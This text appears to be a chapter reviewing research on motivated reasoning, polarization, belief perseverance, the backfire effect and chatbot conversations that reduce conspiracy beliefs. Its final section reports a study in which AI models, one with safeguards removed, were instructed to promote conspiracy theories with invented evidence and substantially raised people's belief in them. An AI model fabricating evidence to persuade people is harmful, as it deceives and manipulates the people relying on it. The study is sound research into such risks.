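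The results depend heavily on what the researcher measures. A person can call a study worthless, say it hardly affected her, and still give a different answer after reading it than she did before.

### The capital punishment experiment

The best-known experiment of this kind is the 1979 study that Jern and colleagues modeled with Alice and Bob. The psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, with opposite conclusions, on whether the death penalty deters murder. For each study, the student first saw a card with only the result, then a card describing the methods and some criticisms of them. The students rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, and after each card they said how far their own views had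 moved. All the scales ran from −8 to 8.

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reports the original figures and compares them with those from 118 people who went through the same procedure online in 2014.

| Average answer | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing was the study that found deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
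| How convincing was the study that found none? | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| How far has your belief in deterrence moved? | +1.4 | −1.8 | +2.8 | −3.5 |

In both years, each side preferred the study that agreed with it and said that reading the two studies had strengthened its original view. But when the 1979 students had read only a card stating a study's result, both sides said they had moved towards that result, whether it was that the death penalty deters murder or the opposite. They diverged only when they read the methods and criticisms. Supporters then said that even the study finding no deterrence had left them more convinced that the death penalty deters murder. This fits the two-stage account, in which people avoid an unwelcome conclusion by finding fault with the evidence for it.

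However, the last row of the table contains only people's own reports of how they had changed. Someone asked how far a study moved her may simply answer according to which side she is on. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four more studies and again found polarization in what people reported about capital punishment. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes pushes a person from a moderate view to an extreme one, but not often. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's attitudes before and after reading has found polarization.

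They also pointed out that everyone in 1979 read the same mixed pair of studies, so there was no comparison group. Their own experiment randomly assigned 686 participants to read two studies that found deterrence, two that found none, or some other combination. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* gives the corrected estimates on a seven-point scale of support for the death penalty. Supporters ended up 0.68 points more favourable after reading two studies that found deterrence than after reading two that found none. For opponents, the difference was 0.23 points in the same direction, but the estimates behind that figure were too small to distinguish from chance.

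People's beliefs about deterrence changed more clearly than their support for the punishment. Each study that found deterrence raised liberals' belief in it by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered conservatives' belief by about 0.5 points. So although people had seemed to polarize when they described their own reactions, the researchers' comparison of groups showed that they had moved towards the evidence.

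Guess and Coppock found much the same on gun control when they surveyed a national sample of 2,122 Americans within weeks of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Some participants saw graphs suggesting that states with strict gun laws have less gun crime and fewer gun deaths, some saw graphs suggesting the reverse, and some saw neither. Support for stricter laws was 72% in the first group, 62% in the second and 69% in the third.

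The researchers acknowledged that a few people could move away from the evidence even when the average moved toward it. Other experiments have produced less encouraging results. Druckman and McGrath describe one in which Zhou showed Republicans eight messages from former congressmen calling for government action on climate change. None increased support for action, and three reduced it. But a politician's appeal is weaker evidence than a study, and a listener who thinks the politician is working against her interests may have good reason to do the opposite of what he recommends.

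### Arguments about guns and affirmative action

The political scientists Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, suspected that earlier researchers had failed to find polarization because their materials were too dull and their measures too crude. They took their arguments from real campaign groups, such as the National Rifle Association, and measured attitudes before and after with six questions instead of one. In two experiments, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University, they did the following:

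1. The students gave their views on either gun control or affirmative action.
2. They chose eight arguments to read from a board of 16. Each was hidden behind a button that named the group it came from.
3. They gave their views again.
4. On the other issue, they rated the strength of four arguments for each side, giving their views before and after.

The researchers repeatedly asked the students to be fair and told them they would have to explain the issue to other students. Even so, those who knew most about politics chose arguments from their own side 70% to 75% of the time. Students with strong views or good political knowledge also rated their own side's arguments as stronger. They spent four to seven seconds longer, or a quarter to a half more time, on arguments they disagreed with. In the second experiment, students listed their thoughts about some of the arguments, and most of their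 thoughts about opposing arguments were critical.

Unlike most earlier researchers, Taber and Lodge also found polarization when they compared answers from before and after the experiment. Among the most knowledgeable third of the students who rated arguments about affirmative action, those whose attitudes started one point apart ended up about 1.27 points apart on average. Students with strong views also polarized, as did those who had judged the arguments most one-sidedly, but those who had judged them most evenly did not.

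These results are weaker evidence than the capital punishment experiment with random assignment. Each came from a subgroup of around 40 students, and no comparison group answered the questions twice without reading anything in between. People who choose what to read end up with different evidence, so the polarization after that task is not evidence against the uniformity claim. The students were also reporting their attitudes to policies, and two people can agree on every fact about affirmative action but still disagree about whether it is fair.

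Guess and Coppock looked for the same effect in people who began with extreme opinions on the minimum wage. Videos arguing for an increase raised the minimum wage these people preferred by about 71 cents an hour, and videos arguing against one lowered it by about $1.54. Their strong views did not make them move away from opposing arguments. This doesn't refute Taber and Lodge, whose students read arguments from both sides and could favour their own, but it suggests that their finding may not extend far beyond such cases.

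### Are good reasoners more biased?

Taber and Lodge's most politically knowledgeable students were also among the most biased. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has argued that skill at handling numbers can have the same effect. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a short test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Participants then saw the results of a made-up experiment on a new skin cream, in a table like this one (the figures here are only an illustration):

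| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 200 | 80 |
| Did not use the cream | 100 | 20 |

The cream appears to do harm, since only 71% of the people who used it got better, compared with 83% of those who did not. A quick look suggests that it works, because more of its users got better than got worse, and more people got better with it than without it. The researchers chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would lead to the wrong answer.

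Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with crime falling or rising instead of rashes getting better or worse. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half the participants, so the correct answer favoured the cream or the ban in some versions and counted against it in others.

As expected, the most numerate people did much better than the others on the skin cream question. On the handgun ban, answers were less accurate and depended on people's politics, especially among the most numerate. Kahan and his colleagues attributed this to identity-protective cognition, reasoning that keeps a person's beliefs in line with those of the groups she depends on. One voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but if it differs from that of her friends and colleagues, she may lose their trust.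 Someone who is good with numbers has more ways of defending the opinion she needs to hold. The researchers thought that few factual questions become signs of group loyalty. Americans do not divide along party lines over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, for example.

The experiment measured whether people read a table correctly, not whether the table changed their opinion of handgun bans. The result can also be explained without loyalty. A numerate person has good reason to check her first impression of the table if it contradicts what she thinks she knows, and she can find her mistake. She has less reason to check if it agrees.

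Later researchers have mostly failed to find the effect of numeracy. When Ballarini and Sloman reported an early failure, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, published a post questioning whether their replication was convincing. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several more studies that did not find the effect, including *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) and a modified version with Western Europeans by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) designed a study with criticisms of the earlier replications in mind, using a large sample chosen to represent the American population. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* reports that they did not find the effect either. These findings count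 against the idea that numerate people are more biased, but they don't settle whether people in general misread political data.

*Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) tested a similar idea by measuring beliefs directly. Like Hill's study of political facts, it gave people hints of known reliability. In the first study, 501 Americans said how likely each of 16 political claims was to be true, such as a claim that only 10 cents of every dollar given to the Clinton Foundation went to charitable causes. After each answer, they saw the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", which they knew was right two times in three. This is a likelihood ratio of 2, so someone who began at 50% should have moved to 67% after "TRUE" or 33% after "FALSE". People who did better on a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers followed Bayes' rule more closely, and there was little sign that they were more politically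 biased. But a one-word hint contains no argument for a clever person to criticise, so Kahan could still be right about longer and more complicated evidence.

### Why a biased rating may be honest

Nearly all of these studies found that people rate evidence more highly when they agree with it. Many researchers have taken this as a sign of motivated reasoning, but the observational equivalence problem, which Koehler raised in 1993, applies here too.

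Suppose a woman is 80% confident that the death penalty deters murder. She hears about a new study and thinks it equally likely to be sound or unsound. She expects sound studies to reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones only 50% of the time. If the study finds that the death penalty deters murder, she should be 60% confident that the study is sound. If it finds the opposite, she should be only 34% confident, even though the methods are identical. A researcher who asked her to rate the two versions would record a strong bias.

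But the unwelcome result should also lower her confidence in deterrence from 80% to 63%, and a welcome result from a second study would bring it back to 80%. So an honest reasoner can rate the study that supports her view above the one that contradicts it and finish where she began, which is close to what the better experiments on capital punishment found. This excuse for uneven ratings applies only if she can't fully judge the methods for herself. If she knew from the description exactly how the researchers worked, their result would give her no further reason to doubt their competence.

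In a 1987 experiment by Kunda, which Tappin and colleagues describe, people's ratings of research likewise differed from its effect on their beliefs. Kunda showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical of the research than men or women who drank little, yet they became considerably more worried about getting the disease. If Kunda had asked only what they thought of the research, she would have concluded that it had not persuaded them.

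Giving people matched information does not separate political motives from prior beliefs. Tappin and colleagues point out that a researcher who reverses a result so that it offends conservatives usually also reverses whether it fits what conservatives already believe. Comparing people with different levels of knowledge does not separate the two either. Druckman and McGrath discuss an experiment by Bolsen and Druckman in which a message about the scientific consensus on climate change persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not knowledgeable Republicans. Either political motives or distrust of climate scientists could explain why the message did not persuade them.

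Liberals and conservatives can respond to the same information in the same way and both move further from the truth. In one experiment, a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory made both groups less likely to believe that there is a scientific consensus on climate change.

### Random teams

Researchers can separate motive from prior belief by giving people a new loyalty unrelated to what they already know. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes a 2026 study in which the social psychologist Tyler Hubeny and his colleagues Nahon and Gawronski did this. More than 600 Americans took a sham personality test that randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. The participants then judged whether statements were true or false, such as a claim that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

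The researchers distinguished between how well people could tell true statements from false ones and how readily they accepted either kind. Suppose ten true statements and ten false ones favour Spain. A member of Team Spain accepts eight of the true ones and five of the false ones, while a member of Team Greece accepts five and two. They are equally good at telling true from false, but the member of Team Spain accepts these statements more readily. Hubeny and his colleagues found this kind of difference, with people accepting statements more readily if they favoured their own team and less readily if they favoured the other.

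Because participants were assigned to teams at random, the teams should not have differed in what they knew about Spain and Greece. The result is therefore good evidence that wanting a claim to be true can make people accept it. It also refutes the idea that partisan bias always results from different news sources. However, participants judged claims presented without evidence, and probably had to guess at many of them. The researchers did not test whether people would have resisted good evidence against their team. Someone who guessed in Spain's favour might still have changed her mind as soon as she saw a list of Nobel laureates.

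### Testing whether order matters

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, devised a test that works with real political information. It relies on Bayes' rule, under which the order in which people learn things doesn't affect what they end up believing. Suppose a Democrat thinks there is a 50% chance that a proposal on her state's ballot is a good idea. For her, support from Democratic politicians triples the odds that it is, and a certain argument against it halves them. She should end up 60% confident in the proposal, whichever she hears first. But if she already knows that her party supports it and wants her party to be right, she may dismiss the argument and stay at 75%. If she hears the argument first, she doesn't yet have that reason to dismiss it.

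In the first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot proposals, including one to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show either two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against the proposal, either before or after seeing the politicians' names, and said how likely they would be to vote for it.

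Party endorsements had a large effect, more than twice that of a favourable argument. People also rated arguments about 10 points higher out of 100 when they already agreed with them. Researchers often call these patterns motivated reasoning, but endorsements mattered no more when people saw them first, and people were no better at remembering arguments that suited their party. A voter who honestly believes that her party usually supports good policies would behave in the same way.

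The second study used some of the same proposals but left out the parties. The researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Everyone read four pieces of information about it, but some learned which side they would argue before reading and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned their side after reading, people assigned to argue in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than people assigned to argue against. Among those who learned it before reading, the gap was nearly 12%.

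So knowing their side in advance affected how people took in the information. In a further analysis, Little and Nunnari found that people preparing to argue in favour came to see the proposal more favourably as they read, even though the information was balanced. This accounted for about half of the order effect. It could have happened even if people did not want the proposal to be good. Someone who has to write a speech in its favour has a practical reason to concentrate on points she can use, and she may not allow for this when she later gives her own opinion.

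The test can also miss some kinds of bias. If people can go back and dismiss an argument once they learn that their party disagrees with it, the order won't matter even though they are biased. The order also won't matter if a motive affects only the prior, by making people more confident in their party's policies before they have read anything. Little and Nunnari acknowledge that almost no experiment could detect this second kind of bias, but they consider it less harmful in the long run because further evidence should overcome it.

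This may explain why randomly chosen teams affected people's judgments while real parties produced no order effect. Someone on Team Spain may start out with a more favourable view of Spain, which would show up in Hubeny's experiment but not in a test of order. Thaler's experiments with uninformative messages also suggest that party loyalty has a small effect on belief. In another experiment that Little and Nunnari cite, Lilley and Wheaton gave people information either as fact or as a hypothetical. People changed their beliefs less when it was presented as fact, particularly if it was unfavourable. The better-designed studies support a modest role for motive, but not the view that partisans are immune to evidence.

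Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians and activists may be the people most prone to motivated reasoning, since they spend so much of their time arguing. Their evidence is indirect, because the participants in both studies were members of the public. Those with strong party attachments showed no more bias than the rest. Politicians might also have learned from experience not to believe their own speeches. To find out, researchers would have to give politicians and voters the same test.

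### Learning which side to trust

If partisans distrust the other side mainly because they expect it to be unreliable, they should trust it more once they learn that it is reliable. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) reports three experiments in which people repeatedly received messages from sources in their own party or the opposing one, and feedback gradually showed them which sources were reliable. At first they gave more weight to their own side, especially if they strongly disliked the other. With experience this preference shrank or reversed, and supporters of both parties came to rely on whichever source was more accurate. This learning did not depend on whether the messages were about politics or whether participants earned money for being right.

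Someone determined to protect her party would not have learned so readily. But the feedback was unusually helpful, and people learned less well when the researchers made it less certain which sources were reliable. In ordinary politics, voters rarely find out whether a claim about the effects of a tax cut was correct, and when they do hear a verdict, it often comes from another source they must decide whether to trust. They can therefore follow the news for years without learning which of their sources are reliable.

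### Can protecting an identity be reasonable?

Carolina Flores, who also argued that beliefs must be capable of responding to evidence, defends some identity-protective reasoning, though most writers on the subject treat it as a fault. In Flores (2025), *Identity-protective reasoning*, she says people do it by searching harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence than in welcome evidence, or by thinking of other explanations for the unwelcome evidence. Men who see eating meat as part of being masculine may do this with evidence that meat is unnecessary for health, and climate activists may do it with evidence that nuclear power is safer than they thought.

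Her first argument is that a group that holds on to an unpopular belief out of loyalty protects against the times when the available evidence is misleading. If everyone followed that evidence, nobody would be left to develop the view that later turned out to be right. Other philosophers have similarly argued that two opposing advocates may uncover more of the truth between them than two neutral investigators would, as lawyers are supposed to do in court. This could be true even if each advocate reasons badly.

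Second, she argues that an individual may be justified too. Members of a marginalized group often meet evidence that unfairly belittles them, because more powerful people have influenced which studies exist and which stories get told. If they took that evidence at face value, they would form false beliefs about themselves. A desire to defend their identity can lead them to examine the evidence more closely and find its flaws. Flores does not extend this defence to dominant groups that invent excuses to protect their position.

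The philosophers Avnur and Scott-Kakures made the opposing case in 2015, writing in a passage Flores quotes that "believing according to one's desires is about as reliable as believing randomly". A person's desires have no general connection with what is true, so the more they influence her beliefs, the less reliable those beliefs become. Avnur and Scott-Kakures were writing about motivated reasoning in general. Flores replies that when the evidence consistently leans against a group, a bias in the other direction can bring its members closer to the truth.

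That may be right, but a critic can say that the correction doesn't require a motive such as loyalty. If someone knows that unflattering reports about her group would appear whether or not they were true, the desire for an accurate belief is enough reason to give them a likelihood ratio close to 1. Loyalty helps only if she hasn't noticed that the evidence is skewed, and then it would make her resist accurate criticism just as firmly. The defence also works only for groups that really are in the position Flores describes. Hampden, who lost almost every argument he had with the scientific world, could have said that powerful people had skewed the evidence against believers in a flat earth.

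## Experiments that try to correct false beliefs

Correcting a false belief means telling people that something they accepted is false, or that the evidence for it was worthless. If beliefs depended only on evidence, people who learned that their evidence was worthless would return to what they believed before they saw it. Psychologists have tested this by giving people made-up evidence and then telling them it was made up.

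### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, gave 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates an unfamiliar task and told them they had done well or badly. According to Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, the task was to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly a test of empathy. The researchers then explained that they had fixed the results in advance. The students understood and accepted this, but those who had been told they did well still rated their ability more highly than those who had been told they did badly, and expected to do better in future. Observers who had watched the session and overheard the explanation made the same mistake about the students, so pride can't be the whole cause.

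Psychologists call this belief perseverance. To find out why it happens, Anderson and colleagues chose a subject that few students cared about. They gave 60 Stanford undergraduates case studies of two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful. Half the students read that the successful firefighter had preferred risky choices on a written test, and the other half read that he had preferred cautious ones. Each student wrote a page explaining the pattern. The researchers then told 40 of them that the cases were fictitious, that other students had received the opposite pattern, and that nobody running the experiment knew the true one. All the students then estimated how often good and bad firefighters would make the risky choice. The table shows the average difference between the two estimates, in percentage points.

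| Case studies | Students who still thought the cases were real | Students who knew they were invented |
|---|---|---|
| The risk-taker succeeded | +51.8 | +36.0 |
| The cautious man succeeded | −14.2 | −1.3 |

Ten other students, who did not know which firefighter had succeeded and had no pattern to explain, gave an average difference of +25.5. Learning the truth moved both groups towards that figure, but the gap between them only shrank from 66 points to 37.

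This result is a clearer counterexample to the uniformity claim than Cohen's example of philosophers from Oxford and Harvard, who may have heard different arguments. Once the students knew that the cases were invented, both groups had the same evidence about firefighters, namely none, and they had been assigned their case studies at random.

Anderson and colleagues thought the explanations were partly responsible. Someone who has worked out why cautious men make bad firefighters still has her theory after the case studies are discredited, and it still seems plausible. A second experiment, in which only some students had to write an explanation, supported this. The students had reason to distrust their explanations, because they knew that other people had explained the reverse. A good explanation can be a reason to believe something, but if a person could explain either result equally well,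 the fact that she has explained one of them has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence for that result.

When Ross and colleagues told students that their scores were fake and also explained belief perseverance, the tendency to keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false, most of the students' false beliefs about their own ability disappeared.

### Retracted news

People can also keep relying on a false report after it has been corrected. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) asked 61 students at the University of Michigan to read 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that a closet near a short circuit contained oil paint and gas cylinders. For some students, a later message said that the closet had been empty. All the students then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

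Students who had read the correction gave an average of 3.4 answers that fitted the story of carelessly stored paint and gas, though 80% of them remembered the correction. Students who had never read it gave 3.9. A third group read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders, and gave only 1.1 such answers, so having the words in mind was not enough to explain the higher averages.

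This is the continued influence effect. It doesn't necessarily mean that people still believed the retracted report. When the researchers asked outright what caused the fire, only 13% of all the students named the paint and gas. Many students seem to have used the paint and gas to explain the toxic smoke and explosions without being willing to blame them for the fire.

One early explanation was that readers draw conclusions from a report before the correction arrives and can't trace them all afterwards. Johnson and Seifert describe this as an editing problem in *Memory and Discredited Information*, but they found that the retracted report also affected conclusions that people could have drawn only after the correction. They proposed that a bare denial leaves events in the story unexplained. If readers are told only that the closet was empty, they have no other explanation for the explosions,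 so they go back to blaming the paint.

They tested this by giving some of a new group of 81 students a replacement explanation. After learning that the closet was empty, these students read that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances. They gave an average of 2.6 answers that fitted the paint story, compared with 4.1 among students who got only the denial and 2.1 among students who had never heard of the paint. But they still mentioned the paint or the cylinders about as often as the others did.

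People may also fail to recall the correction when they need it. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) compared this explanation with the idea that readers build each statement into a mental picture of the event and don't fully rebuild it after a retraction. The 435 participants read a news report containing a claim and a retraction, each from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some learned who the source was just before reading each statement and others just afterwards. If the problem were recall, knowing the source should have helped in both cases, because everyone knew it by the time they answered questions. But the source affected people's judgments only if they had known it before they read the statement. This favours the mental picture explanation, although that explanation did not account for all of the results.

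In this experiment, the order in which people learned things affected what they believed, even though politics and desire played no part. Under Bayes' rule, the order should not matter. Two people who had read the same claim, the same retraction and the same facts about the sources could reach different conclusions because one of them had learned about the sources a few moments later.

Retracted claims can affect judgments of people too. *Does truth matter to voters?* describes an experiment by Ecker and colleagues in which a robbery report named Aboriginal Australians as police suspects, then retracted this. Asked why the shop owner had trouble understanding the robbers, some participants answered that the robbers spoke an Aboriginal language, which the report never mentioned. But *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments on a person's reputation, and only one found a continued influence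 of the retracted claim, which was small.

### The backfire effect

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that a correction had backfired among conservatives. Their participants read a mock news article in which a real quotation from President George W. Bush implied that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Some versions added that the official Duelfer Report had found neither stockpiles nor an active programme. *Nudges in a post-truth world* recounts that conservatives who read the correction agreed more strongly that Iraq had had the weapons than conservatives who did not.

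This is the backfire effect, and it counts against the direction claim unless the readers had some reason to treat the correction as a bad sign, as one of the bank customers did with the denial. It became one of the best-known findings about political belief, though the early results were inconsistent. Nyhan and Reifler found it in 2005, but when they tried again in 2006, according to *Processing political misinformation*, the correction led conservatives to change their beliefs in the right direction. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the war had become less important to conservatives by then.

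The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested for the backfire effect on a much larger scale, using corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. They concentrated on the divisive subjects where backfire seemed most likely, but no correction produced it. It did not appear in the two experiments in *Processing political misinformation* either.

Some researchers also feared that corrections might backfire by repeating the myth, since people might later remember it but forget that it was false. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) traces this idea to an unpublished study of a flyer that listed "myths" and "facts" about the flu vaccine. Half an hour after reading it, people misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts. The 2020 paper calls this the only clear demonstration of the effect. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023)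 reported a failure to reproduce a similar result with vaccine myths.

Poor measurement probably produced some of the earlier findings. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* notes that researchers who measure a belief with a single question are more likely to observe backfire. People's answers to one question vary for trivial reasons, such as a misread word. In a small subgroup these errors may not cancel out, so a researcher who compares several subgroups will sometimes find one that seems to have moved the wrong way. Averaging the answers to several questions makes this less likely.

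In 2021 Nyhan himself argued that researchers and journalists had exaggerated how general the backfire effect was, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. He thought it was more important to ask why false beliefs still survive for years.

### Persuasion in parallel

Part of the answer may be that corrections don't bring opposing sides closer together. Alexander Coppock, who ran the death penalty experiment with Andrew Guess, argued in his book *Persuasion in Parallel* that this is the normal result of political persuasion. In a long series of survey experiments, the same information moved people on opposite sides of an issue in the same direction and by similar amounts.

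Suppose a supporter of a policy is 80% confident that it works and an opponent is 30% confident. Both read a discouraging study, and their confidence falls to 75% and 25%. Each has moved in the direction the evidence supports, but they are still 50 points apart. Someone who measured only the gap would conclude that the study had no effect. Parallel movement supports the direction claim and counts against the uniformity claim, much as the card draw did with ideal reasoners.

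A person can also accept a correction without changing her politics. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood showed people fact-checks of claims by Donald Trump, including his suggestion in a convention speech that crime was rising sharply. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on how favourably they viewed him. This need not be irrational, because a voter may have many reasons for supporting a candidate and may never have thought he was careful with statistics. Researchers therefore can't tell from her vote whether she accepted the fact.

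The effects of corrections also fade. In his 2021 review, Nyhan concluded that the gains from fact-checks often neither last nor build up, because people forget the corrections or hear the original claim again from politicians and the media.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists thought that beliefs in conspiracy theories, which explain events as the work of powerful people plotting in secret, were the most likely to be immune to correction. One theory was that these beliefs satisfy needs that facts do not meet, such as the need to feel in control or unusual. But most corrections give every believer the same facts, even when believers have different reasons. One person may doubt the moon landings because of the waving flag and another because of the shadows, and a leaflet about shadows would not address the first person's doubt.

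In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, used GPT-4 Turbo, an AI model made by OpenAI, to answer each believer individually. Across two main experiments, 2,190 American believers went through the following steps:

1. The participant described a conspiracy theory that she found convincing and gave her evidence for it.
2. The AI summarised the theory in one sentence, and she rated her confidence in it from 0 to 100.
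3. She exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI, which took about eight minutes. In the treatment group, the AI had instructions to persuade her that the theory was wrong. In the control group, it discussed firefighters, American medical care, or cats and dogs.
4. She rated her confidence in the same sentence again.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% in the treatment group and 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. In the treatment group, 27% ended below the midpoint, meaning they thought the theory more likely false than true, compared with 2% of the control group. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points.

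The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. The participants' average belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. Even assuming that everyone who failed to reply had gone back to their original belief, most of the effect remained. The effect lasted much longer than that of a typical fact-check. People also became slightly less confident in conspiracy theories that the AI had not discussed.

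A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. Belief did not fall significantly when the participant had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, an American intelligence programme of mind-control experiments. There were too few of these cases to measure the effect precisely, but it differed from the effect on the other theories. Belief still fell among people who said their theory was extremely important to their view of the world, but only by about 6 points more than in the control group.

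### Removing one ingredient at a time

A conversation with an AI contains more than evidence. People may have trusted the AI because it seemed neutral, enjoyed being listened to politely, or given in to the sheer amount of fluent text. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,290 believers in *Just the Facts*, changing one feature at a time to find out which of these mattered.

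| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Original version | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief, which halved the length of its messages | 13.8 |
| Exchange presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

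Only the last version differed clearly from the original. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but instead of giving evidence, it told stories, drew analogies and asked them to think of those affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

In a second study, with 903 believers, belief fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation and by 1.4 points after a conversation about an unrelated subject. A single message replying to the participant's own reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, so most of the effect didn't require a conversation.

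Trust in the AI played a smaller part. People who said they trusted AI systems changed their beliefs more, but even among people whose trust was well below average, belief fell by about 11 points more than in the control group. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, which reports a separate experiment with 955 people, found that it made no significant difference whether researchers introduced the AI as an AI or as a human expert. *Just the Facts* found no clear evidence that belief in a theory was harder to change when a person's friends and family shared it.

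These comparisons could reliably detect only large differences, of 6 or 7 points in the first study, so politeness or apparent neutrality may have contributed a little. The instruction to avoid facts also removed things such as sources, precise figures and reasoning all together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

*Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* found that belief can weaken without new facts. Some believers talked with a chatbot that asked about their reasons and doubts but offered no information, and others reflected in writing. Both groups became less confident in their conspiracy theory. So did people who reflected on a harmless belief, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and by about as much. The study selected people who had rated a belief between 6 and 9 out of 10, and some of them would probably have given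 a lower rating the second time anyway. But some of the fall may be real, because people who try to state their reasons may find they have fewer than they thought. That would fit the 3.8 points that remained in *Just the Facts* when the AI gave no evidence.

Reflection did not change the beliefs of the people most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere. In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, belief fell by about 9 points more than in the control group among people who believed nearly all of 15 common conspiracy theories. The comparison is rough because the studies differed in other ways, but it suggests that counterevidence sways some people whom reflection doesn't.

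The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that believers ignore evidence, but they also fall well short of Lyell's hope that a plain demonstration would settle the matter. In the second study, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9, so the typical participant still thought her theory was probably true. Only 23% of those who began above the midpoint ended below it. For one person to move from 80.5% to 65.9% under Bayes' rule, the conversation would need to be about twice as likely if her theory were false as if it were true, which makes it no stronger as evidence than one card in the two-deck problem.

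It is unclear whether people should have changed their beliefs more, because nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for a conversation with a chatbot. Someone who can't check the AI's facts, and suspects it would argue against her theory whether or not the theory was true, has good reason to discount what it tells her. But someone who knows that the AI replied accurately to her ten best arguments should probably have changed her beliefs much more.

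### Arguments for a false theory

If people respond to evidence, we might hope it is easier to argue them out of a false belief than into one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory she was unsure about and rated her belief in it between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. The AI's instructions allowed it to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. A separate AI fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

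| AI and instructions | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the AI raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation full of invented evidence. Participants also rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as somewhat stronger than the arguments against them, and said they had learned more new information from the arguments in favour.

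The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. After the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have lied, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. This correction lowered average belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant who had been 99% sure about the chemicals ended at 10%.

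When the AI was required to be accurate, it no longer argued for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often argued against it. These conversations lowered belief by an average of 14 points. In the rest, the AI still tried to promote the theory, but with only about two-thirds of its former effect. It still had some effect because true statements can mislead. For example, an AI could truthfully tell someone that governments have sometimes run secret experiments on their citizens, and leave her to conclude that the experiment alleged by the theory is real.

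A fourth experiment used four of the most advanced models at the time. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. So the effect of these conversations depended much more on what the AI was willing to tell people than on people's ability to notice that it was false.

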